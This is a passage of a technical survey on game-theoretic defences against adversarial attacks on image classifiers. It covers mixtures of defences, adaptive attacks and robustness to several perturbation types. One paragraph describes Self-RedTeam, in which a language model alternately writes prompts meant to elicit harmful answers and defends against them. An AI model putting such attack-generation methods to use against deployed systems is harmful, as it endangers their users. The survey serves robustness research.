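| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA hardly changes the best robust accuracy. Its main advantage is that it largely avoids the robust overfitting seen with the other methods, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls. Measured with ten steps of PGD, robust accuracy fell from 46.74% to 39.90% for the PGD-trained network, but only from 45.67% to 45.39% for the network trained on ten steps of BETA. Robey and colleagues conclude that overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. The results are consistent with that, but BETA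 also calculates nine perturbations for each image where PGD calculates one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra perturbations from that of the loss.

They also used BETA to test nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 30 steps and a single start, it ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack, and the robust accuracies it measured differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points from AutoAttack's. But with the same number of steps, APGD-T, an existing targeted attack, lowered accuracy slightly more than BETA on eight of the nine classifiers and equally on the other.

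BETA was not always the strongest attack on the networks in the training experiment either. The best network trained on 20 steps of BETA had an accuracy of 46.91% against ten steps of BETA but 45.27% against APGD, so an attacker with the right objective can still do worse than one with a better search.

Attacking each wrong class separately takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Training with BETA already took much longer than training with PGD on CIFAR-10, where each image has nine wrong classes, and each image in the usual version of ImageNet has 999.

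## What do the games say about an attacker with several attacks to choose from?

An attacker who can aim at several wrong classes has several attacks to choose from, and can also choose between search methods such as PGD and APGD. Pal and Vidal's theorem does not show how to make that choice. The attacker in their game may randomise but never needs to, because FGM is a best response to every defence.

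Their MNIST measurements give no reason to mix attacks either, since FGM was always the stronger attack on the linearised model and PGD was always the stronger one on the true network. Mixing helps when each attack works well against some defences and badly against others, as in the two-by-two table with defences D1 and D2.

### Solving a game from a table

Suppose the attacker has a finite list of attacks, called the attack menu, and the defender has a finite list of defences. Someone runs every attack against every defence and records rᵢⱼ, the robust accuracy of defence i under attack j. If the defender uses defence i with probability pᵢ, the best mixture is the solution of a linear programme:

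maximise v, subject to p₁r₁ⱼ + p₂r₂ⱼ + … ≥ v for every attack j,

where the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1. Each inequality requires the mixture to keep an accuracy of at least v under one of the attacks. The attacker solves the dual programme, choosing a probability qⱼ for each attack:

minimise u, subject to q₁rᵢ₁ + q₂rᵢ₂ + … ≤ u for every defence i.

In the two-by-two table, the defender's conditions are 80p + 30(1 − p) ≥ v and 20p + 70(1 − p) ≥ v, where p is the probability that the defender chooses D1. Both are equalities when p = 0.4 and v = 50. The attacker's programme has the same optimal value, so u is also 50.

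A computer can solve programmes like these quickly, even for large tables. Filling in the table is the hard part, because every entry requires running a good attack on many inputs.

### Mixing real defences

Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues built such tables in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, or GaME. It first appeared as a preprint in 2022 and then, with a stronger set of defences, as a journal article in September 2025. The preprint has seven defences for CIFAR-10:

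- Two versions of Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which alters each image with one or five randomly chosen transformations before classifying it.
- Two networks with "friendly" adversarial training, which stops each training attack early once it has succeeded. One is a ResNet, a standard image network, and the other is a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.
- Trash is Treasure, which deliberately attacks the incoming image using one network and classifies the result with a second network trained on such images.
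- Two spiking networks, whose units have non-differentiable activations. They have no special protection against attacks.

Mahmood and colleagues first checked whether an attack designed for one defence also works on others. They took 1,000 images that all the defences classified correctly, altered them to attack each defence separately, and tested the altered images on the other defences. On average, an altered image fooled another defence only about 22% of the time. Images designed against BaRT with one transformation fooled the adversarially trained transformer less than 1% of the time.

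Attacks transferred better between defences that contained similar networks. Images designed to fool the adversarially trained transformer fooled it 75% of the time and fooled Trash is Treasure, which also contained a transformer, 78% of the time. A defender therefore gains little by adding a second defence that fails on the same images as the first.

The attacker had 49 attacks to choose from, one on each of the seven defences and two kinds on each of the 21 pairs of defences. An attack on a pair combines the gradients of both networks to search for a single perturbation that fools both. If a defence is randomised, the attack averages its gradient over several random draws.

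In equilibrium the defender uses five of the seven defences. The table shows how often it uses each one and the robust accuracy of each, in per cent, against five of the attacks. The last column is the accuracy of the mixture, calculated from the other entries.

| Target of the attack | BaRT, five transformations | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained transformer | First spiking network | Second spiking network | Mixture |
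| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Share of draws* | *23.6* | *36.5* | *3.5* | *27.0* | *9.4* | |
| BaRT | 17 | 84.5 | 94 | 71 | 78.5 | 65 |
| ResNet | 87 | 45 | 84 | 68 | 59.5 | 64 |
| First spiking network | 86.5 | 86 | 95.5 | 0 | 82 | 63 |
| ResNet and transformer | 65 | 58 | 47 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| BaRT and first spiking network | 60 | 85 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 83.5 | 56 |

The mixture's lowest accuracy against any of the available attacks is about 56%. The lowest accuracy is 45% for the ResNet, the best single defence by this measure, and about 52% for choosing among all seven defences with equal probability.

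An attack aimed at the first spiking network reduces its accuracy to zero, so it is useless on its own. The defender still uses it for more than a quarter of the images, because the attacks that defeat it usually leave the other defences with high accuracies. A defence is useful in a mixture when it fails under different attacks from the others, so ranking defences by their worst cases can be misleading.

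The attacker also uses five attacks in equilibrium, each aimed at a pair of models. It attacks the ResNet and the transformer together 62% of the time, and no single defence keeps more than 67% accuracy under that attack.

The result was similar on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, but the percentages were much lower. The best single defence guaranteed 11% and the mixture about 22%.

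### Voting and refusing to answer

The defender can also draw a group of defences and let them vote. Each possible group is a row in the table, so seven defences give 127 rows. This adds little computation, because each network processes each attacked image only once and the computer can then count the votes for every group. In one test with seven defences, running the networks on 22,400 attacked images took most of 2.9 hours, while evaluating the groups and solving the game took about five minutes. Voting raised the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56% to 63%.

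A further version gives no answer when labels tie for the most votes. The attacker then has to make enough networks output the same wrong label, which is harder than making each network wrong, whatever wrong labels they output. This rule raised the guarantee on CIFAR-10 to 82%.

A defence that rejected every image would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. In the preprint, Mahmood and colleagues therefore add "do nothing" to the attacker's options, so that rejecting an unaltered image counts against the defender. On CIFAR-10, the best defence had a clean accuracy of about 83%, nearly the same as its robust accuracy, as one would expect if the defender had balanced the "do nothing" option against the others.

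Counting a rejected attack as a success for the defender makes sense when the system can pass difficult cases to a person. If the system has to act on every image, an attacker who only wants to stop it from working can win by causing rejections.

### The gains of 18 and 27 points

The journal version adds a much stronger defence, a network adversarially trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70%, compared with 45% for the best single defence in the preprint. The number of attacks available rises to 64 for CIFAR-10 and 25 for Tiny ImageNet, all limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.031, or about 8/255.

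GaME with rejection raises robust accuracy over the best single defence by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on Tiny ImageNet. In the preprint, the gains were about 37 and 46 points. Adding one good defence roughly halved the apparent benefit of mixing on CIFAR-10, so these gains depend heavily on the single defence used for comparison.

The gains also come with a loss of clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 falls from 96.3% to 89.1% while robust accuracy rises from 70% to 88%. Mahmood and colleagues average the two measures. On Tiny ImageNet this average is 47.25% for the best single defence, 49.30% for the best GaME defence that always answers, and 56.60% for the best one that may refuse, so most of the improvement there comes from allowing the defence to refuse.

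These figures are for what Mahmood and colleagues call a non-adaptive attacker, who must use the same attack, or choose among attacks with the same probabilities, for every image. An adaptive attacker knows the defender's probabilities and picks the best available attack for each image.

The difference can be large. Suppose the percentages in the two-by-two table come from ten images. Attack A1 fools D1 on images 1 and 2 and D2 on images 1 to 7. Attack A2 fools D1 on images 1 to 8 and D2 on images 1 to 3. The defender uses D1 with probability 0.4.

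| Images | Chance that A1 succeeds | Chance that A2 succeeds | Better attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | Either |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | A2 |
| 4 to 7 | 60% | 40% | A1 |
| 8 | 0% | 40% | A2 |
| 9 and 10 | 0% | 0% | Neither |

Either attack alone causes five errors on average. An attacker that chooses between them separately for each image causes 3 + 4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.8 errors, so the defender's accuracy falls from 50% to 42%. If the defender knows it faces this attacker, it should toss a fair coin to choose between D1 and D2, which raises its accuracy to 45%.

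Ada-GaME, the adaptive version of the method, makes this calculation for real defences. For each image, it finds the attack with the highest chance of success against the mixture, and chooses the mixture's probabilities to minimise the average of these chances. This average is a convex function of the probabilities, so a computer can find the best mixture in small steps.

The table gives the average of clean and robust accuracy, in per cent, for the best version of each defence. Mahmood and colleagues did not test single defences against the adaptive attacker.

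| Defence | CIFAR-10, non-adaptive | CIFAR-10, adaptive | Tiny ImageNet, non-adaptive | Tiny ImageNet, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single defence | 83.15 | – | 47.25 | – |
| Groups chosen with equal odds | 77.25 | 57.55 | 45.10 | 38.05 |
| GaME or Ada-GaME, with rejection | 88.55 | 76.00 | 56.60 | 46.75 |

Optimising the probabilities still helps against the adaptive attacker, at least when the defence can reject inputs. The advantage over equal odds is then 18.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 on Tiny ImageNet. The article gives 12.1 points for Tiny ImageNet, but that seems to be a comparison with a weaker kind of vote. On Tiny ImageNet, the versions of Ada-GaME without rejection did worse than the best group chosen with equal odds.

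The results don't establish that mixing beats the best single defence against an adaptive attacker. Mahmood and colleagues left out single defences "in the interest of fairness", because researchers don't usually design or test them for this kind of attacker. That reason is weak, since AutoAttack, a standard test for single networks, also keeps whichever of its attacks succeeds on each image. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion-trained network would still have the higher average unless its robust accuracy fell from 70% to below 55.7%. The 18-point gain therefore applies only to an attacker who cannot choose separately for each image.

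### What happens when someone invents another attack?

The value of a finite game is a guarantee only against the attacks included in the game and mixtures of them. If attack A3 is added to the two-by-two table, the original value may no longer hold.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 80 | 20 | 25 |
| D2 | 30 | 70 | 20 |

The old mixture's accuracy under A3 is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 20 = 22%, down from the 50% it guaranteed in the first game. The solution to that game was correct, and the defender could not have predicted the drop from the first two columns.

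Solving the new game barely helps the defender, whose best strategy is now to use D1 with probability 10/11. This gives about 24.5% under both A2 and A3. The attacker stops using A1, and uses A3 with probability 10/11 and A2 with probability 1/11. To get back to 50%, the defender would need a new defence that resists A3.

The preprint contains a real case of this kind. Mahmood and colleagues tested a detector that combined two undefended networks and rejected an image if they disagreed. Their ordinary attack on pairs of networks left its accuracy at 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Tiny ImageNet. They then designed an attack meant to also make the networks agree on a wrong label, which lowered the accuracies to 10.4% and 0%.

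Testing on new images doesn't reveal this problem. Mahmood and colleagues calculated the mixture from 800 adversarial images per attack and tested it on another 200. In one set of tests, the linear programme's predicted accuracy differed from the measured accuracy by only 1.73 points on average, and 150 images per attack were enough for reasonable results. The table is therefore accurate for the attacks it includes, but the 200 test images came from those same attacks, so they cannot show how the mixture would do against a different one.

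GaME's menu also leaves out attacks on more than two defences at once, though an attacker who knows the whole mixture would probably want to attack all its members together. Mahmood and colleagues say that their method needs a lot of computation and works poorly with three or more networks. When they attacked three undefended networks together, the second spiking network still had an accuracy of 45.5%, although an attack on that network alone reduces it to 1.6%. The group of three had an accuracy of 54.6%. These accuracies may be high only because the search for a common perturbation failed, and a better search could lower the value of the game.

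### How have randomised defences fared against adaptive attacks?

Several randomised defences looked strong until someone designed a suitable attack. The gradient often changes with every random draw, so a step that follows the gradient from one draw may fail against the next. Attackers usually average the gradients over many draws to deal with this. Mahmood and colleagues combined this averaging with momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction.

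The new attack worked much better than the earlier ones in the comparison. BaRT with ten transformations kept 59.5% accuracy under the best earlier attack and 23.2% under the new one. The transformer version of Trash is Treasure kept 52% and 8.3%, respectively. An earlier attack that averaged over random draws had succeeded against Trash is Treasure at most 20% of the time.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues use mixtures that draw one of two fixed networks at random for each answer. Each network therefore always determines its own share of the answers, whereas in a vote a majority can overrule the rest. Pinot and colleagues point out that other researchers had already broken several voting defences with adaptive attacks.

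Their own mixture seemed to hold up. It led ordinary adversarial training by 0.55 to 0.42 under adaptive PGD, which here followed the average loss of the whole mixture. It also led by 0.53 to 0.35 under another strong attack, Carlini and Wagner's, which is limited by the ℓ2 norm.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested mixtures of this kind again in 2022 and concluded that adaptive PGD had made them look more robust than they were. The following example shows how that can happen. The input is a single number, and the data point is at 0 with the label +1 and a budget of 1. One classifier has the score 0.5 − x, the other has the score 0.5 + x, and the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin.

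Moving the point right from 0 raises the first classifier's hinge loss and lowers the second's by the same amount, so the average loss is flat between −0.5 and 0.5. PGD starts at 0, where the gradient is zero, and stays there, so a tester would report an accuracy of 100%. But moving the point to 0.6 fools the first classifier, which the defender uses half the time, so the true robust accuracy is 50%.

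Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack avoids this problem by taking the classifiers one at a time. It tries to push the input across each classifier's boundary and keeps a change only if it makes the mixture wrong more often. They found randomised ensembles more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary adversarially trained networks, so the 13-point advantage over adversarial training should not count as evidence that the mixture is more robust.

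This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns best responses in a two-class game with a penalty for attacking, because adaptive PGD was not a best response. Weak attacks can also distort a game table. If the attack on a mixture or a randomised defence is weak, the entries in its row overestimate its accuracy, and the linear programme will then tend to choose that defence.

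### Randomising over a continuous range

The players in a finite game choose from a list. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let the players choose from a continuous range instead. Their model starts from Brückner and colleagues' game between a filter and a data generator.

In the main version, the filter, a linear support vector machine, draws its weights from a Gaussian distribution, and the data generator draws the position of each altered sample from another. Each player chooses the average and spread of its own distributions to minimise its expected cost. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium under conditions similar to those of the original game.

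The equilibrium may not be unique, because the sufficient condition for uniqueness requires a penalty on the constant term b, and a support vector machine usually has none. Rota Bulò and colleagues keep the usual form. They argue that stronger penalties would guarantee a unique equilibrium but would also restrict the players so much that the filter might learn a weaker defence.

Neither player in this version gains from randomising. Each player's cost is convex in its own choice, so the average choice does at least as well as a random one, as in Meunier and colleagues' result for convex losses. The penalties for large weights and for moving samples also rise with the spread of the random choices. Each player therefore does best with the smallest spread that the rules permit. In the experiments, the rules required a variance of at least 0.001 for the attacked samples and 0.000001 for the weights.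 The players randomise only because the rules require it, unlike the defender in the two-by-two table, who benefits from the 0.4 mixture.

The game can still produce a useful filter. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary moved towards the legitimate class, so an attacker had to make a malicious sample look more like a legitimate one. Rota Bulò and colleagues then tested filters against an attacker who knew the classifier and moved every malicious sample straight towards the boundary. This attacker differs from the one in their model. On the MNIST digits 1 and 3, the new filter did about as well as Brückner and colleagues' filter. On 6 and 7, it did about as well as the worst-case filter that assumes a limited number of altered features. Both established filters are deterministic, so these digit tests provide little evidence that the new filter's randomness helps.

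### When the defender doesn't know which menu the attacker has

A defender may know all the attacks but not which of them a particular attacker can use. A Bayesian Stackelberg game models this by dividing attackers into types with known probabilities. The defender announces a mixed strategy, and each type of attacker then chooses its best response from the attacks it can use.

Suppose that 60% of attackers know only A1 and the rest know both A1 and A2. If the defender always uses D1, its accuracy is 80% against the first type and 20% against the second, which chooses A2. The average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%, better than the 50% from the old mixture. But if only 40% of attackers know only A1, always using D1 gives 44%, which is worse than the old mixture. A defender that misjudges the shares can therefore lose more accuracy than it would have gained by accounting for the types correctly.

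MTDeep, which Sailik Sengupta and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies this kind of game to a set of neural networks. The defender switches between the networks at random, as a "moving target", and legitimate users are one of the types it may face. Accuracy on clean inputs therefore counts towards the payoff in proportion to how often legitimate users appear, as in the earlier example where only one input in ten was attacked. The approach depends on the networks failing under different attacks, which is also what made the spiking networks useful in GaME. Mahmood and colleagues criticise earlier combinations of defences, including MTDeep, for leaving out adaptive attacks. Their own game gives both players more options, such as attacks on several networks at once for the attacker, and voting and rejection for the defender.

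A game with several types of attacker still depends on the list of attacks it includes. If a new attack appears, the defender has to measure how well it works and decide which types can use it.

### Can training extend the menu?

The double oracle method is one way to extend a menu of attacks. It solves the current game, searches for the strongest attack on the defender's mixture, adds that attack to the menu and solves the game again. The defender can add new defences in the same way. In a finite game, the method ends at an equilibrium of the whole game if each search finds a true best response.

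In the example, the search would start from the 0.4 mixture and find A3. If the defences stay the same and A3 is the strongest attack on that mixture, the value of the full game must lie between 22% and 50%, because the mixture guarantees 22% and adding attacks can never raise the value above 50%. If the search misses A3, the defender will wrongly believe that the mixture guarantees 50%. The result therefore depends on how good the search is, as it did in the re-test of Pinot and colleagues' mixture.

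Self-play training goes further by not fixing the list of attacks in advance. The attacker and defender learn together, and each new version of one creates new problems for the other. In 2025, Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues applied this to language models with a method called Self-RedTeam. A single model alternates between attacker, writing prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, and defender, trying to answer safely. Another model judges the results, and reinforcement learning improves both roles. The attacker can write any text, so its strategies include prompts that no researcher has listed.

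Liu and colleagues also show that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will answer every prompt safely. A defender can always be safe by refusing, so the value of a zero-sum game over safety is perfect safety. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to any prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so their strategies would not be an equilibrium.

The guarantee assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, which is hard to achieve. Learning algorithms explore a limited number of prompts and can stop when neither the attacker nor the defender finds an improvement nearby, even though a better attack exists elsewhere. The guarantee also requires that the model playing the attacker can produce every prompt a real attacker might use. If that model never writes in some language or never hides a request in computer code, those prompts are not among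 its options in practice, even if the rules permit them.

An equilibrium under the judge's scores makes the defender safe only by the judge's standard, and the attacker gets no reward for finding a harmful answer that the judge accepts. If the payoff measures only safety, a model that refuses every request is an equilibrium defender, so training must also reward useful answers to harmless prompts. GaME similarly needed "do nothing" among the attacker's options to keep its detector from rejecting everything. Once usefulness counts, refusing can lower the defender's payoff, and the short argument for perfect safety no longer applies without further assumptions.

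## What if the attacker can use different kinds of perturbation?

The attacks in GaME's tables all keep to one ℓ∞ budget and differ only in how they search for a perturbation. An attacker might also change a few pixels a lot, or rotate the picture. If the rules allow several types of perturbation, they also have to specify how the attacker may combine them:

- A choosing attacker picks one type for each input and uses its full budget. The permitted set is the union of the sets for the separate types.
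- A splitting attacker divides a single budget between types, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ budget and half of the ℓ2 budget.
- An adding attacker spends the full budget of every type on the same input.

Suppose a linear two-class score has weights w = (3, 4), and the attacker's budgets are 0.1 under ℓ∞ and 0.15 under ℓ2. By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by at most 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 and the ℓ2 attack by at most 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. Because the score is linear, the effects of two perturbations add, which gives the other rows of the table.

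| Attacker | Largest drop in the score |
| --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ only | 0.70 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.75 |
| Chooses between them | 0.75 |
| Splits the budget evenly | 0.725 |
| Splits the budget in any proportion | 0.75 |
| Adds both full budgets | 1.45 |

A split gives a weighted average of 0.70 and 0.75, which can't exceed 0.75, so the splitting attacker does best by using only ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the choosing and splitting attackers are equally strong against every linear two-class classifier, whatever the data. The adding attacker is stronger and can change the label of a point with a score of 1, which the other two can't do.

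Tramèr and Boneh study only choosing and splitting. Adding may be more realistic, since an attacker who has rotated a picture can still add noise to it at full strength. But the combined change is larger, so a person is more likely to notice it.

### Why the equality needs a flat boundary

The splitting attacker can reach any point on a straight line between an input altered by one type of perturbation and the same input altered by the other. If the region where the classifier gives the right label is convex and contains both ends of such a line, it contains the whole line, so an attacker who splits does no better than one who chooses a single type. With two classes, both regions can be convex only if the boundary is flat. With three or more classes and linear scores, every region is still convex, so the two attackers still do equally well, even though Pal and Vidal's equilibrium may no longer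 hold.

The budgets in the table can't show what changes when the boundary is curved, because splitting adds nothing against any classifier under those budgets. The corners of the ℓ∞ square are only 0.141 from its centre, so the square fits inside the ℓ2 disc. Suppose instead that the budgets are 1 under ℓ∞ and 1.5 under ℓ1. The point halfway between the permitted perturbations (1, 1) and (1.5, 0) is (1.25, 0.5). Its largest entry is above 1 and its entries add up to 1.75, which is above 1.5, so neither type can reach it alone. If the classifier has a small pocket of errors there, only the splitting attacker can use it, because the choosing attacker is limited to one type.

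Tramèr and Boneh say their proof extends to classifiers that are linear within the two balls around each data point. This condition is slightly too weak, because the pocket lies outside both balls. The classifier has to be linear over every point the splitting attacker can reach.

### Trade-offs between types

With the same budgets, two types of perturbation can together defeat every deterministic classifier, even when neither could alone. Suppose one data point is at (0, 0) and another, with the opposite label, is at (2.5, 1). Using only ℓ∞ or only ℓ1 perturbations, the attacker can't move them to the same place, so some classifier labels both correctly despite the attack. But an attacker who can use both types can move the first point to (1, 1) with an ℓ∞ perturbation and the second there with an ℓ1 perturbation, so any deterministic classifier gets one of them wrong.

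Tramèr and Boneh prove that a similar conflict arises in data with one strong feature and many weak ones, much like the data on which Balcan and colleagues' alternating training failed. For example, suppose the strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 97.7%, and there are 10,000 weak Gaussian features, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04 (an ℓ∞ limit) or make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2 (an ℓ1 limit).

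| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Combining the features doesn't help. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the averages of the weak features, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong one. An input with label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack looks exactly like an input with label −1 after the ℓ1 attack, so the classifier has to treat them alike. Its accuracies under the two attacks can therefore add up to at most 100%, and an attacker who can choose between them can hold its accuracy to 50% or less.

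With other budgets, a nonlinear classifier can resist an attacker who chooses one kind of perturbation, but no classifier can resist one who splits the attack between both kinds. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with at least 200 weak features. Their classifier uses the sign of the strong feature but ignores its size, which limits what an ℓ1 attacker can gain by changing it. It is right at least 65% of the time against the choosing attacker. The splitting attacker uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the averages of the weak features to zero and one third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

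The equality fails for rotations, even with a linear classifier, because a small part of the rotation budget can lower the score almost as much as the full budget. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a rotation or shift moves the strong feature to one of N positions. Suppose N is 49, a point has a score of 1.1, and either full-strength noise or the worst rotation alone would lower it by 1. If the worst position is next to the original one, the attacker can reach it with 2/49 of the rotation budget and use the other 47/49 for noise. Together they lower the score by about 1.96, which flips the label.

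They also trained networks on whichever type of attack was strongest for each image, then measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | Types of perturbation | Choosing attacker | Splitting attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh treat the first row as evidence that splitting is no stronger than choosing for ℓp perturbations, which is expected if the network is nearly linear around the data. The difference is only about 31 images, but a splitting attacker who found these errors would have found some curvature in the network. The differences for rotation are too large to dismiss.

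The trade-off between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 was moderate on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 perturbations kept 66.2% against those. A single network trained on both types kept 65.7% under ℓ∞ and 62.5% under ℓ1. Against an attacker who could choose either type, it kept 61.1%, about five points below the best possible result without a trade-off.

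A defender could instead draw one of the two specialised networks at random. The ℓ∞ specialist has 16.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, and the ℓ1 specialist has 53.4% under ℓ∞ attack. If the attacker commits to one type of perturbation but can tailor it to the network drawn, the best mixture uses the ℓ∞ specialist 19% of the time and guarantees about 57% accuracy. The single network is the better defence here because it guarantees 62.5% against the same attacker.

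### Do ℓ∞ and ℓ2 defences cover each other?

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, explain the trade-off geometrically. They take an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume and prove that the share of the volume they have in common shrinks to zero as the number of entries grows. With two entries, their upper bound on this share is 98%. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 entries, their formula gives about 10⁻¹³. (Their table lists 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which doesn't follow from the formula, though either number is practically zero.)

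This is because most of a high-dimensional cube lies far from its centre. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 0.99, with little variation. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a radius of only 0.83.

But attackers don't choose perturbations at random, and the volume argument would apply to real attacks only if adversarial examples were spread evenly. For a linear classifier, protection against attacks in one norm always gives some protection against attacks in the other. If the classifier resists an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 at a given input, it also resists an ℓ2 budget of at least 0.031 there, and of about 1.72 if all 3,072 weights are equal in magnitude. So the overlap depends on the weights, which are not part of the volume calculation.

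Araujo and colleagues also tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that training on one kind of attack gave partial protection against the other. An undefended network had 0% accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 PGD. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy to 43% under ℓ∞ PGD and 37% under ℓ2 PGD, while training on ℓ2 attacks raised it to 37% and 52% respectively. Araujo and colleagues describe the ℓ2 robustness of ℓ∞ training as "almost null", which is hard to reconcile with its 37% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD.

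Araujo and colleagues' measurements show how an attacker gets past a defence trained against the other type of perturbation. When an ℓ2 attack was used on an undefended network, the largest change to any entry averaged 0.075. On the ℓ∞-trained network it averaged 0.200, because the attacker concentrated the same total ℓ2 length on fewer entries. Training on a random choice between the two types gave 40% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 55% under ℓ2 attack, but lowered clean accuracy from 85% to 80%. They don't report accuracy against an attacker who chooses the type for each image.

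### Training against the union

The obvious way to train against an attacker who can choose the type of perturbation is to run a separate attack for each type and train on the perturbation that does the most damage. If every attack found the most damaging perturbation of its type, this method would train on the most damaging perturbation of any type.

In practice, the searches can fail. Tramèr and Boneh found that an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the attacker's budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of zero, so an attack can't tell from the gradient what would happen if one of them rose above 0.3. The network's accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD, but an attack that doesn't use gradients reduced it to 14.0%. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together had the same weakness, and its accuracy was only 52.4% when the attacker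 could choose any of the three.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines the searches in a method called Multi Steepest Descent (MSD). At each step, MSD tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the ball for that norm, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The search can switch between norms, but the final perturbation still satisfies one of the three budgets.

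They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. They then tested it on 1,000 images with many attacks, including some that don't use gradients, and counted an image as an error if any attack succeeded.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
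| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD reached 47.0% accuracy against the union, 6.4 points above the best simpler method and only one point below its own accuracy under ℓ∞ alone. On MNIST, it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for training on the worst of the separate attacks. MSD was also easier to tune on MNIST. About 40% of the MSD settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 50% accuracy in a quicker test, whereas only 10% of the settings for training on the worst attack gave more than 40% accuracy.

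### Where robustness to several types stands in 2026

The best figures have risen slowly since then. *RAMP* (2024) reports union accuracies of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, which it describes as the state of the art. These come from larger networks than the one Maini and colleagues used, so better training can't account for all of the gain over 47.0%.

Classifiers that rank well under ℓ∞ attacks can still be weak against attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Their worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ robustness. The classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

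In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to keep the strengths of specialised networks within one classifier. They train one network on ℓ1 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks, then find a curve between the two sets of weights along which every network has some robustness to the union. Networks near each end are better against the attack used to train that end, while ℓ2 robustness peaks in between. The final classifier uses several of these networks as "experts". They share most of their layers, and a router picks an expert for each input at the remaining layers.

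The router doesn't make this a mixed strategy, because an attacker who knows the classifier can work out which expert will receive an altered image. Such an attacker could steer the image to an expert that is weak against the perturbation, so Zhang and Wang exclude experts with poor worst-case robustness. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their classifier reached a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method they tested, but it still misclassified more than four fifths of the images under attack. On ImageNet-100, the gain was 2.13 points.

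### Which theorems already allow a union?

Several of the game-theoretic results hold for a union of perturbation sets because they depend only on which altered inputs the attacker can reach. In Dai and colleagues' linear programme, the conflict at (1, 1) between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations becomes another constraint.

Kim and Kwon's existence theorem also applies. For closed norm balls, a cost function that is zero when the perturbation is in the union and infinite otherwise meets the theorem's conditions. The corresponding cost functions for splitting and adding also meet them. An optimal classifier and an optimal attack therefore exist for each of the three attackers, as long as the defender may assign any probability to each label at each input.

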